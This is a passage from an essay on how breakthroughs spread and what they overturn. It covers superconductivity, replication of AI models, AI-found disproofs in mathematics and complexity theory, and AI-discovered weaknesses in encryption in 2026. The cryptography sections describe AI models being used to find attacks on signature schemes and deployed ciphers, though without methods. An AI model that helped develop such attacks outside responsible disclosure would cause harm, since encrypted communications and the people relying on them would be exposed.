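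The next evening the American Physical Society held a special session at the Hilton hotel in New York. More than 2,000 people crowded into a room with 1,200 seats, and others watched on screens outside. About fifty speakers gave short talks until after three in the morning. Most reported replications of earlier results and small advances. Physicists later called the session the "Woodstock of Physics", after the 1969 rock festival.

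By the end of the year, a new assumption had formed about what was possible. An industrial physicist told the *Wall Street Journal* that so many people had searched among the copper oxides that they should already have found any that worked much above 90 K. On 22 January 1988, a Japanese newspaper reported superconductivity at up to 105 K in a copper oxide containing bismuth. The report gave no proportions, structure or method of preparation, but Chu's group made the material work in three days. Two other laboratories had reported superconductivity at 8 K in a closely related compound the previous summer. Chu had written "exciting, more study needed!" on their preprints but had not followed up. Chu and colleagues think that someone who pursued this clue could have found the new family at least six months earlier. Here the rush after a breakthrough delayed part of the spillover, because researchers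 were concentrating on variants of the same compound.

### What came of the excitement

Hundreds of laboratories were working on the new materials in 1987, according to that year's Nobel Prize press release. By some estimates, physicists published more than 100,000 papers on them within two decades. Companies also reacted quickly. Gwynne's *Superconductivity Surge Mobilizes Lab Chiefs* reported in 1987 that more than fifteen companies had approached Chu about investing in his work.

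US federal spending on high-temperature superconductors rose from $45 million in 1987 to about $130 million in 1990, according to the *Executive Summary* of a 1990 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. Another chapter of the report, *The U.S. Response to High-Temperature Superconductivity*, explains that agencies had taken nearly all of this money from other research, including programmes on advanced ceramics and older superconductors. The new field's budget alone therefore overstates how much research the discovery added.

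In 1987 people expected the new superconductors to bring power lines that wasted almost no electricity, levitating trains, and smaller, faster computers. Three years later, the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was more cautious. It thought magnetic sensors and simple microwave devices were realistic within five years, and medical and industrial uses within ten to fifteen. Uses in power and transport would take more than fifteen years, if they were feasible at all. OTA argued that even a room-temperature superconductor would do little for levitating trains in the United States, because land and track account for most of the cost.

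American firms expected on average to sell their first product in 1992, while Japanese firms, which were spending about 50 per cent more, expected to wait until 2000. The Japanese firms were closer. At the twentieth anniversary of the New York session, Grant said that no company was making a profit from high-temperature superconductors. Engineers have since found more uses for them. A German utility connected a kilometre-long superconducting cable to the grid in Essen in 2014, and in 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems tested a powerful magnet for fusion reactors that used a compound from the yttrium family. But most hospital scanners still use older alloys and liquid helium.

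In *After the Breakthrough* (1997), the sociologists Helga Nowotny and Ulrike Felt study how high-temperature superconductivity became an established research field. They describe a short period of intense excitement, when the press raised hopes of commercial uses, and then a cooling-down before governments set up national programmes. They conclude that scientists could no longer expect to find good conditions for such work and had to create them, which took "extraordinary effort, time, and energy". Making a sample was easy in 1987, but a laboratory that wanted to spend ten years turning a brittle ceramic into wire needed funding that would continue after press attention faded.

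### Replication lags compared

Repetition is the easiest stage to measure. The table measures time from the first public report of each result, which favours groups that heard the news early.

| Result | First public report | Repetition | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 6 January 1939 | Copenhagen, 13 January 1939 | 1 week |
| Superconductivity at 35 K | September 1986 | Tokyo, by 28 November 1986 | under 3 months |
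| Superconductivity at 105 K | 22 January 1988 | Houston, January 1988 | 3 days |
| GPT-3 (language model) | 28 May 2020 | Naver, May 2021; Meta, May 2022 | 12 and 23 months |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek, 20 January 2025 | 4 months |

Otto Frisch heard about the fission experiment at Christmas from his aunt Lise Meitner, to whom Hahn had written, and repeated it in Copenhagen about three weeks later. Bohr brought the news to the United States on 16 January, and physicists at Columbia saw the energetic fragments on 25 January. Laboratories in Washington, Baltimore and Berkeley had seen them too by about the end of the month. They needed only uranium, a neutron source and a detector, which most nuclear laboratories already had.

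GPT-3 was far harder to reproduce, although OpenAI had described its design in a paper. Building a similar model required thousands of expensive chips and engineers to run them. The South Korean company Naver announced a model of similar size a year later but kept it private. Meta took almost two years to offer researchers a comparable model, including the weights (the trained numbers) they needed to run it themselves.

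OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, yet the lag was shorter. The main idea was to train a model by trial and error to reason at length before answering, using problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, already had a strong model to start from, so it did not have to repeat the most expensive step. It published its weights and method, and within days Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had reproduced the effect on a small scale for about $30. It is unclear how independent DeepSeek's success was, because OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

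In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of which are open, were seven months behind American ones. Both estimates are averages since 2023 and predate most 2026 models. They measure general ability, not how long a particular breakthrough takes to spread.

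### The unit distance problem

In mathematics, all four stages can take place within a few weeks. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is well chosen. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so if the unit is √65 grid steps, each point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at that distance. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more neighbours, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly with *n*. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can reach *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) for some constant *c* > 0, and conjectured that for any fixed *ε* > 0, no arrangement could reach *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* is large enough.

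OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction replaces the flat grid with a many-dimensional one, built from number systems that extend the ordinary fractions, and projects it onto the plane. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of pairs reaches *n*^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ > 0.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), which gives δ as about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture, but *n*^δ would reach 2 only if the number of points, *n*, had about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. One of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton, then tightened every step and raised δ to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). With that value, *n*^δ reaches 2 at about 2 × 10²¹ points.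 The best known upper limit for δ is one third, and Sawin considers his own value far from optimal.

Sawin's paper appeared within days, but he had seen the proof before the public did. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI had privately asked him and several others to verify it, and the company could already cite his figure in its announcement. The time between the announcement and his paper was therefore shorter than the time he needed.

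The method also spread to other problems. On 31 May Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, published a blog post linking it to Erdős's sum-product problem, which concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can have. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The version for whole numbers remains open. In July *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applied the kind of number system used in the method to another geometry question, about keeping points away from one another's lines. The paper credits the decisive new idea to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro.

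### Were several groups already close?

Follow-up work can appear soon after a breakthrough without being caused by it. If the ingredients were already widely available, other groups may have been close and would have succeeded soon anyway. Some may already have finished, as Minzer's group had months before it heard the rumour about OpenAI.

The classic evidence for this view comes from discoveries that more than one person made independently. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in 1922, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that inventions become almost inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. Robert Merton later studied 264 cases and went further, claiming that even a discovery credited to one person could in principle have been made by others. Someone who reads that a rival has succeeded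 usually drops the project, leaving no record of a second discovery.

Lists of repeated discoveries, like Clarke's collection of failed predictions, contain only the cases that fit. Chance could also produce the repetition. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two men would reach for the same apple in about 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15. Merton had found 179 discoveries made by two people independently, 51 by three and 17 by four. So repeated discoveries can be common even if no problem is especially ready to be solved, as long as enough people are searching.

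A case from July 2026 is harder to explain by luck alone. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted a proof at 10:35 a.m. on 23 July, and that Seyoon Ragavan of MIT submitted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state to prevent a thief from splitting an encrypted message into two versions that can both be read once the key is revealed. Both proofs show that this is possible for a single bit, without the unproved assumptions that earlier efficient schemes needed.

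Neither team knew about the other, so news of a success cannot explain the second proof. But Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question in the same talk earlier that month, and that both teams gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. Shortly before posting, Ananth realised that the scheme his model first proposed was essentially one that Anne Broadbent and her collaborators had published earlier that year without a proof that it was secure.

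The three-hour gap was partly luck. If two teams each finish at a random moment in the same fortnight, they will finish that close together about 2 per cent of the time. Reporters are also more likely to notice close finishes. But within about two weeks of a talk, two teams had answered a question that had been open for years. This strongly suggests that the new model had put the answer within reach of anyone who asked.

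### Telling the explanations apart

The timing of later successes is one test of whether a breakthrough helps other groups. Suppose ten groups work independently on a problem and each would take twenty years on average. The first success should come after about two years. If it teaches the others nothing, the second should come about 2.2 years later. Superconductivity did not follow this pattern. The record stood for thirteen years, and then three laboratories passed it within a year of one another. Either the Zurich paper helped the other two, or something else had recently made the problem easier for everyone. The new model was an obvious candidate for such a change in July 2026, but there was no candidate of comparable size in 1986.

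Records from before the announcement are better evidence, because they show who was close. For superconductors, they show that the ingredients had been available for years, but hardly anyone was looking for high-temperature superconductivity in copper oxides until the Zurich paper gave them a reason to. The French chemists had worked with a very similar copper oxide, and Soviet chemists had made related ones in the 1970s, but they were all interested in catalysis. Also in the 1970s, the physicist Alexander Rusakov repeatedly saw signs of superconductivity near 90 K in copper chloride. His purer samples behaved worse, and the memoir of Ginzburg's group suggests that he was seeing the effect of a trace of copper oxide.

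The unit distance problem is similar. Alon and colleagues trace the main steps of the proof to ideas already in the literature, some of them decades old. Yet most experts believed the conjecture and had put more effort into proving it than refuting it. A Mathematical Association of America column attributes the AI's success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and persisting with known methods. Sawin could improve the result so fast because those methods were already available, but their availability does not explain why nobody had found the original result in eighty years.

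Citations might provide a large-scale test, though they show only what people used, not what prompted them to use it. Funk and Owen-Smith (2012), in *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, score a patent by what later patents cite. Each later patent counts +1 if it cites the invention alone, −1 if it also cites the earlier work the invention built on, and 0 if it cites only the earlier work. The score is the average of these values. If follow-up drew mainly on common ingredients, the score should be low because many later papers would keep citing those ingredients. But the unit distance proof would probably score low as well, because it sent mathematicians back to old theorems about number fields that few of them would otherwise have applied to geometry.

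An experiment would be more convincing, and AI models make one possible. A researcher could give many copies of the same model an open problem, tell half of them that someone had solved it, and compare the results. One anecdote already suggests an effect. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on Erdős's problems and found, Quanta Magazine reports, that it made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got better results when their prompts made the problem seem easier than it was. This was not a controlled trial, and an effect on a language model may not carry over to people.

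### What makes follow-up fast

Four conditions predict most of the lags: cheap materials, a simple recipe, researchers who are ready to start, and a quick way to check the result. The yttrium compound of 1987 met all four. Its ingredients were ordinary chemicals, the recipe was just mixing and baking, thousands of physicists already had the instruments, and a magnet and liquid nitrogen were enough for a first test. Fission also met them for any laboratory that already had uranium and a neutron source. GPT-3 had a fairly simple recipe but was very expensive to make. SpaceX's rivals, which lacked both cheap materials and a quick way to test their designs, took almost ten years to land an orbital booster after SpaceX did.

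Outsiders may most easily overlook the need for researchers who are ready to start. The groups that moved first in 1986 had spent years studying unfashionable oxides, and Sawin already knew the number theory that the unit distance proof required. A simple recipe also helps little if success depends on tacit knowledge, as it did with the TEA laser.

The same conditions speed up the refutation of false breakthroughs, which helps explain why other laboratories disposed of LK-99 faster than cold fusion.

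Each stage needs its own forecast, because the conditions can hold at one stage but not the next. A student could bake a superconducting pellet in 1987, but a power company needed kilometres of flexible wire, a cooling system and years of evidence that the cable would not fail. Mathematicians who wanted to use the unit distance construction elsewhere needed only the paper and the background to understand it.

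## When other results depend on the fallen assumption

A breakthrough can also undermine work that other people have already finished. Many theorems, designs and plans are conditional results, which depend on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians and computer scientists publish many of them because they can often show that one statement follows from another long before they can prove either. If someone proves the assumption, the results derived from it are proved too. On 6 October 2026, a proof of the unique games conjecture confirmed many limits on approximate solutions in this way. On 26 October, another assumption that computer scientists had used for decades, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false.

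### A limit on logic puzzles

ETH concerns a kind of logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. Each puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Here is a small example:

- *x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is true
- *x* is false, or *y* is false, or *z* is true
- *x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is false

Making *x* true and the other two variables false satisfies all three clauses. Three variables have eight possible settings, and each clause excludes a different one, so five settings work.

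A puzzle with *n* variables has 2^*n* settings, and no computer could try them all once *n* reaches a few hundred. By 2026 the best algorithms needed about 2^(0.39*n*) steps. That is a big improvement, but the exponent still grows in proportion to *n*, so doubling the number of variables squares the running time.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(ε*n)) time, where the O allows for a constant factor. This is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). If it is true, researchers might still lower the constant in the exponent from 0.39 to 0.1 or 0.01, but they could not bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

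### Carrying the limit to other problems

Computer scientists used ETH mainly to show that other problems are hard. They did this with reductions, which are quick ways of translating one problem into another. For example, a 3-SAT puzzle can be translated into the independent set problem, which is to choose a given number of points in a network so that no two are linked. The network has three points for each clause, one for each condition, and the three are linked to one another. Every two points that contradict each other, such as "*x* is true" and "*x* is false", are also linked.

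The puzzle has a solution exactly when someone can choose one point from each clause without choosing a linked pair. The example above becomes a network of nine points. Choosing "*x* is true" from the first clause, "*y* is false" from the second and "*x* is true" from the third gives a solution, in which *z* can be true or false.

A puzzle with *m* clauses becomes a network of 3*m* points. So if an algorithm could solve the independent set problem on *N* points in 2^(*N*/1000) steps, it could solve 3-SAT in about 2^(3*m*/1000) steps. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane had also shown how to replace a puzzle with too many clauses by a collection of puzzles that have only a few clauses per variable. Together, these steps meant that ETH ruled out any algorithm for independent set that runs in 2^o(*N*) time, where o(*N*) means anything that grows more slowly than *N*.

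By 2026 researchers had published hundreds, perhaps thousands, of limits like this. They helped people decide when to stop looking for a faster algorithm.

### The refutation

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on Monday 26 October that one of their models had disproved ETH, according to Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP. Both companies published proofs that Lean had verified. Their algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in a time of

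2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The exponent is *n* multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for every positive ε it eventually falls below ε*n*, which ETH had ruled out.

Four days later, Majdoddin (2026) analysed the method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's algorithm turns the puzzle into one very large sum over a network in which every node is linked to every other. It rewrites this sum as a combination of sums that are easier to compute, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra round squares the number of nodes the algorithm can start with and divides the exponent of the running time by √2. Squaring a number only doubles its logarithm, so the exponent shrinks by a factor that grows as the square root of the logarithm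 of the network's starting size. The log log *n* comes from the step that thins out puzzles with too many clauses.

A saving that depends on the square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. The table shows the factor that multiplies *n* in the exponent, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden by the O notation.

| Variables *n* | log *n* | log log *n* | log log *n* / √log *n* |
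|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 (about a million) | 20 | 4.32 | 0.97 |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 100 | 6.64 | 0.66 |
| 2^10000 (3,011 digits) | 10,000 | 13.29 | 0.13 |

For puzzles with between 16 and 65,536 variables, the factor is at least 1, which is no better than trying every setting. To beat the older algorithms, it would have to fall below 0.39, which happens only at around 2^550 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

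With the real constants, the puzzles must be far larger. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm as published would overtake the best older ones on general 3-SAT puzzles at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Improvements in the same paper reduce this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with about 2.6 billion digits. For counting the solutions of puzzles with only as many clauses as variables, they reduce the crossover from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger puzzles. Stefan Szeider calculated that its main version amounts to trying every setting until the puzzle has more than 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables.

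Majdoddin also proved that, under a simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the same grid pattern as Anthropic's can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, even with better constants, so a practical version would need a different idea.

### Which limits fell

A reduction works in one direction. The translation above shows that a fast algorithm for independent set would give a fast one for 3-SAT, but it does not show the reverse. Refuting ETH therefore did not automatically produce faster algorithms for all the problems that depended on it.

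For independent set, however, the reverse translation is also efficient. It uses one variable for each point, a clause for each link to stop both its ends being chosen, and a small circuit that counts the chosen points. The number of variables stays proportional to the number of points, so the new algorithms also solve independent set in 2^o(*N*) time, and the old limit on it is false.

Other limits have lost their support but may still be true. One applies to a problem called *k* × *k* clique, which uses a grid of *k* rows with *k* points in each, where some points are linked to others. The task is to choose one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes *k*^*k* steps, or 2^(*k* log *k*), and under ETH nobody could do much better. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the new algorithms do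 not break this limit because the direct translations into 3-SAT use either too many variables or clauses that grow too long.

Refuting ETH also refutes every stronger assumption. The best known is the strong exponential time hypothesis, according to which trying every setting becomes close to the best possible method as clauses get longer. The new algorithms work for any fixed clause length, so they refute it as well. Majdoddin points out that either company's result also refutes the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which concerns satisfying as many clauses as possible. Neither company had mentioned this.

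Some authors had protected their work by stating exactly what it assumed. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that, unless the strong hypothesis is false, no method can compute the edit distance between two long strings (the fewest changes that turn one into the other) much faster than the standard one. But their theorem used a weaker assumption, about puzzles with no limit on the length of a clause, and that assumption is still open. Readers who knew only the short version might have thought the result no longer held.

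### The repair

The first replacement for ETH appeared on 27 October, the day after the announcement, when Pasin Manurangsi added an "Almost-Exponential Time Hypothesis" to a revised paper. The hypothesis is that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(*n*^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms are consistent with this because their exponent, though smaller than *n*, is bigger than *n*^0.99 or any other fixed power below *n* when *n* is large. Several other researchers proposed the same hypothesis under the name Weak ETH.

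In November the MIT Hardness Group, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that a new hypothesis had been unnecessary. In 1990, nine years before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which sets a similar limit based on the length of the puzzle rather than the number of variables. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proved that SH and Weak ETH are equivalent.

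Puzzles with too many clauses were again the difficulty in the proof. The usual method splits such a puzzle into 2^(η*n*) simpler ones, where η is a small fixed number. That number of puzzles was harmless under ETH, but it already exceeds the number of steps Weak ETH allows for the whole calculation. The group therefore let η shrink as *n* grows and accepted somewhat more clauses in each simpler puzzle.

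They then gave a general rule for converting old limits. Suppose a reduction turns a puzzle with a total of *s* variables and clauses into a problem of size about *s*^*b*. Then, under SH, no algorithm solves problems of size *L* in 2^O(*L*^(1/*b* − ε)) time, for any ε > 0.

One row of their table concerns the shortest tour through *N* points in a plane. The reduction has to lay out the connections between variables and clauses on a flat surface, which takes about *s*² points, so *b* is 2. An algorithm that found the shortest tour in 2^(*N*^0.49) steps would solve the translated puzzle in about 2^((*s*²)^0.49), or 2^(*s*^0.98), steps. If SH is true, that is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

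Under ETH the corresponding limit was 2^o(√*N*), which matched a known algorithm. For 10,000 points √*N* is 100, while *N*^0.49 is about 91. The new limit is slightly weaker, but choosing an exponent closer to one half makes the difference arbitrarily small. However, SH does not exclude an algorithm that takes 2^(√*N*/log *N*) steps, whereas ETH did.

The general weakness of the repair is that SH cannot distinguish between running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, and some of the most precise results under ETH were about that difference. For *k* × *k* clique, ETH had excluded anything much better than 2^(*k* log *k*), whereas SH excludes only 2^O(*k*^(1−ε)). With 1,000 rows, *k* log *k* is about 10,000 and *k* is 1,000, so an algorithm that took 2^*k* steps would be an enormous improvement, and SH does not rule it out. The same loss affects limits on colouring a network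 and on finding separate paths through one, when researchers measure difficulty by treewidth, which indicates how far a network is from being a tree.

Researchers have proposed two ways of recovering these results. Szeider suggests adopting the old limit on *k* × *k* clique as a hypothesis, and he has derived several other limits from it. Molter starts from an older assumption, that no algorithm can find *k* mutually linked points among *n* in a time of *F*(*k*)*n*^*c*, where *c* is fixed and *F* is any computable function. This recovers the limit on colouring by treewidth, including the logarithm, for algorithms that come with a way to calculate how large a problem must be before a given saving appears. For the problem of finding a string close to several others, it recovers a weaker limit, without the logarithm. As far as anyone knows, SH does not follow from Molter's assumption, so the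 field now needs several assumptions to support most of the results that ETH supported alone.

### Had the research become irrelevant?

Many published theorems lost their original force because they apply only if ETH holds, and it does not. But the reductions, usually the laborious part of such papers, are still correct. The MIT group could start from a different assumption and get a slightly different limit, often without changing the reduction. A *WIRED* headline quoted by Brunner and colleagues therefore overstated the loss when it declared decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

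Soh Kumabe was finishing *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) when the news arrived. The paper gives an algorithm for dividing a network into equal halves with at most *k* links between them. Its running time is 2^O(*k*), apart from factors that grow modestly with the size of the network. Under ETH, the paper's reduction would have shown that no algorithm could do much better. Kumabe instead stated what follows from each possible level of difficulty of 3-SAT, so that readers can work out which limit still holds after any later discovery about 3-SAT. For example, if 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^o(*s*^0.98) time, then the division problem cannot be solved in 2^o((*k*/log *k*)^0.96) time.

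Other computer scientists had little time to be shocked. Aaronson's students came to his office to tell him about the refutation. He mentioned it at the end of a blog post about podcasts, writing that "the endless buffet continues". Three weeks earlier, Josh Alman and Virginia Williams had refuted two other old conjectures with a key idea from an Anthropic model. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. People had believed that this took roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and many conditional limits depended on that belief. The new method takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, which saves about 1 per cent for a million numbers, ignoring constants.

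The 3SUM hypothesis is nevertheless harder to repair than ETH. The algorithms that refuted ETH saved less than any fixed power, so an older and slightly weaker hypothesis was still available. The 3SUM algorithm saves a small fixed power, so a replacement hypothesis needs a new exponent below 2, and nobody has a good reason to choose any particular one.

SH itself could fail next. The main evidence for SH is that people have looked for faster algorithms and not found them, and ETH had the same kind of evidence. Majdoddin adds some support by proving that one restricted version of the method behind Anthropic's algorithm cannot reach the running times that SH rules out, but other versions might. The MIT group's paper ends with a "line of succession", a list of still weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH turns out to be false.

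### Encryption as a conditional result

Engineers also build on unproved assumptions. Public-key encryption lets a browser and a bank that have never shared a password agree on a secret over an open line, but it is secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard. RSA, a widely used system, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, and many newer systems depend on a problem about elliptic curves. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might break such assumptions.

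The refutation of ETH was no threat to encryption. A key has a fixed length, usually a few hundred or a few thousand bits, and its security depends on how long an attack would take at that length. An algorithm that is faster only for problems with at least 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables would not speed up such an attack. Conversely, a method that made factoring a billion times faster might not interest a theorist who studies rates of growth, but it could break a system designed with too small a security margin.

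In July researchers at Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that they had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher. They described the findings openly because neither affected a system in use. In October Aaronson noticed that OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results contained nothing on cryptography. He had heard that AI companies were starting to test quietly whether their latest models could break important systems.

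### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered that some of the cryptographic methods now used online are weaker than people had thought. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers.

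They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or reveal exactly when they made the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The statement came at the end of a confusing week, which Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which outside cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries about systems now in use. Many people connected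 the two announcements, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said they were unrelated. Ben-Sasson (2026), a cryptographer, had already treated them separately in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, an article for *Newsweek*.

Officials also seemed to disagree about how serious the matter was. The NSA's notice called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, "a significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). British officials confirmed that the discovery was real and said it posed no immediate threat.

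The two American assessments are compatible if the danger develops slowly. As the NSA noted, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A bank customer hardly needs to worry about someone reading today's transactions ten years from now, but a government may need to keep an informant's name secret for fifty years. New encryption doesn't protect messages recorded before the switch.

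### A replacement already under way

The timing could have been much worse, because cryptographers had already spent years preparing substitutes for RSA and elliptic-curve systems. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break both, and NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The NSA had already set a deadline of 1 January under its existing rules for national security systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own switch several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems earlier.

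The cryptographer Matthew Green had made this point in July, after the HAWK result (quoted in Willison, 2026). Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing new ones. Weak candidates would fail before everyone depended on them, and the survivors would deserve more confidence.

Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems at once, or that "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt". Impagliazzo described several possible worlds consistent with what mathematicians have proved. In Minicrypt, people who already share a secret key can communicate safely, but public-key encryption is impossible, so there would be no better assumption to switch to. Banks and their customers would have to exchange keys in advance, perhaps on a physical device.

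Nothing found so far shows that we live in such a world. But the post-quantum standards also depend on assumptions, and the theoretical attack announced on 30 November concerned some of the mathematics behind them. It therefore seems unwise to stop after replacing one assumption with another. Otto says the better measure of readiness is agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly when one fails.

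### Bitcoin

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week, while cybersecurity shares rose. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with digital signatures that rely on elliptic curves, and the companies did not say whether their findings affect these signatures. On the day of the joint statement, bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but The Rupture Brief reports that it lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

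If traders thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that bitcoin would become worthless, that would justify a price 5 per cent lower, even if they did not believe the signatures were broken. Bitcoin is also unusually hard to repair because it has no central authority that can install new encryption or reverse a fraudulent payment, as a bank can. Its users would have to agree on a new kind of signature and then move their coins to it. Coins whose owners have died or lost their keys would stay protected only by the old signatures.

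### Announcing a weakness without the method

The companies and the government had to say something, because few organisations will replace encryption that seems to work unless they are given a reason. But attackers also learn from any warning that there is something to find. In this case they learned that the weaknesses are mathematical, affect systems in use, and are absent from the post-quantum standards. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, narrowed the search further with his advice on what to replace: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

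I doubt that this helped attackers much in choosing a target. RSA and elliptic curves were already the obvious ones, and Prince was telling people what to replace, not where the weaknesses are. The news that two companies had succeeded separately, using new AI models, may be more useful to attackers. It suggests that success did not depend on rare luck, and that another group with a similarly capable model would have a fair chance.

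As with the Navier–Stokes rumour, the news matters most to a group that has a strong model but had not thought the attempt worthwhile. The companies withheld exact dates, which would have helped such a group estimate which generation of model it needs. Nobody can yet tell whether the announcement has led anyone else to the same discoveries, and a spy agency that made them would have strong reason to keep them secret.

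Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, opposes slowing such research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger. The joint statement cites her view that holding back legitimate researchers would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing, but she wants organisations to prepare faster and build adaptable defences.

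The December findings support her on the main point. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, stopping one of them would not have prevented such discoveries, and a third discoverer might have told nobody. Prince expects more discoveries like these. The day before the NSA's warning, he told Nolan (2026) in an interview for *‘This isn’t over’* that AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure.

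But the reasons for doing the research don't justify publishing all of it immediately. If other laboratories are several months behind, keeping the methods secret gives defenders those months to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until mid-2027, and many organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will need longer.

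## How often breakthroughs break a trend

The breakthroughs in the earlier sections all changed what people believed. Whether they also interrupted a measured trend is a separate question. The most extensive attempt to answer it from old records comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve in many small steps or a few large ones, and hoped to get a baseline from the history of other technologies.

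AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early it came. This number is the improvement since the last record, divided by the earlier rate of progress, minus the years since that record. The group counts a jump of at least ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of at least a hundred as a large one.

### Measuring a jump

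Suppose the world's strongest crane could lift 10 tonnes in 1900, 20 tonnes in 1950 and 80 tonnes in 1955. Between 1900 and 1950 the record rose by 0.2 tonnes a year. At that rate, the next 60 tonnes would have taken 300 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 295 years.

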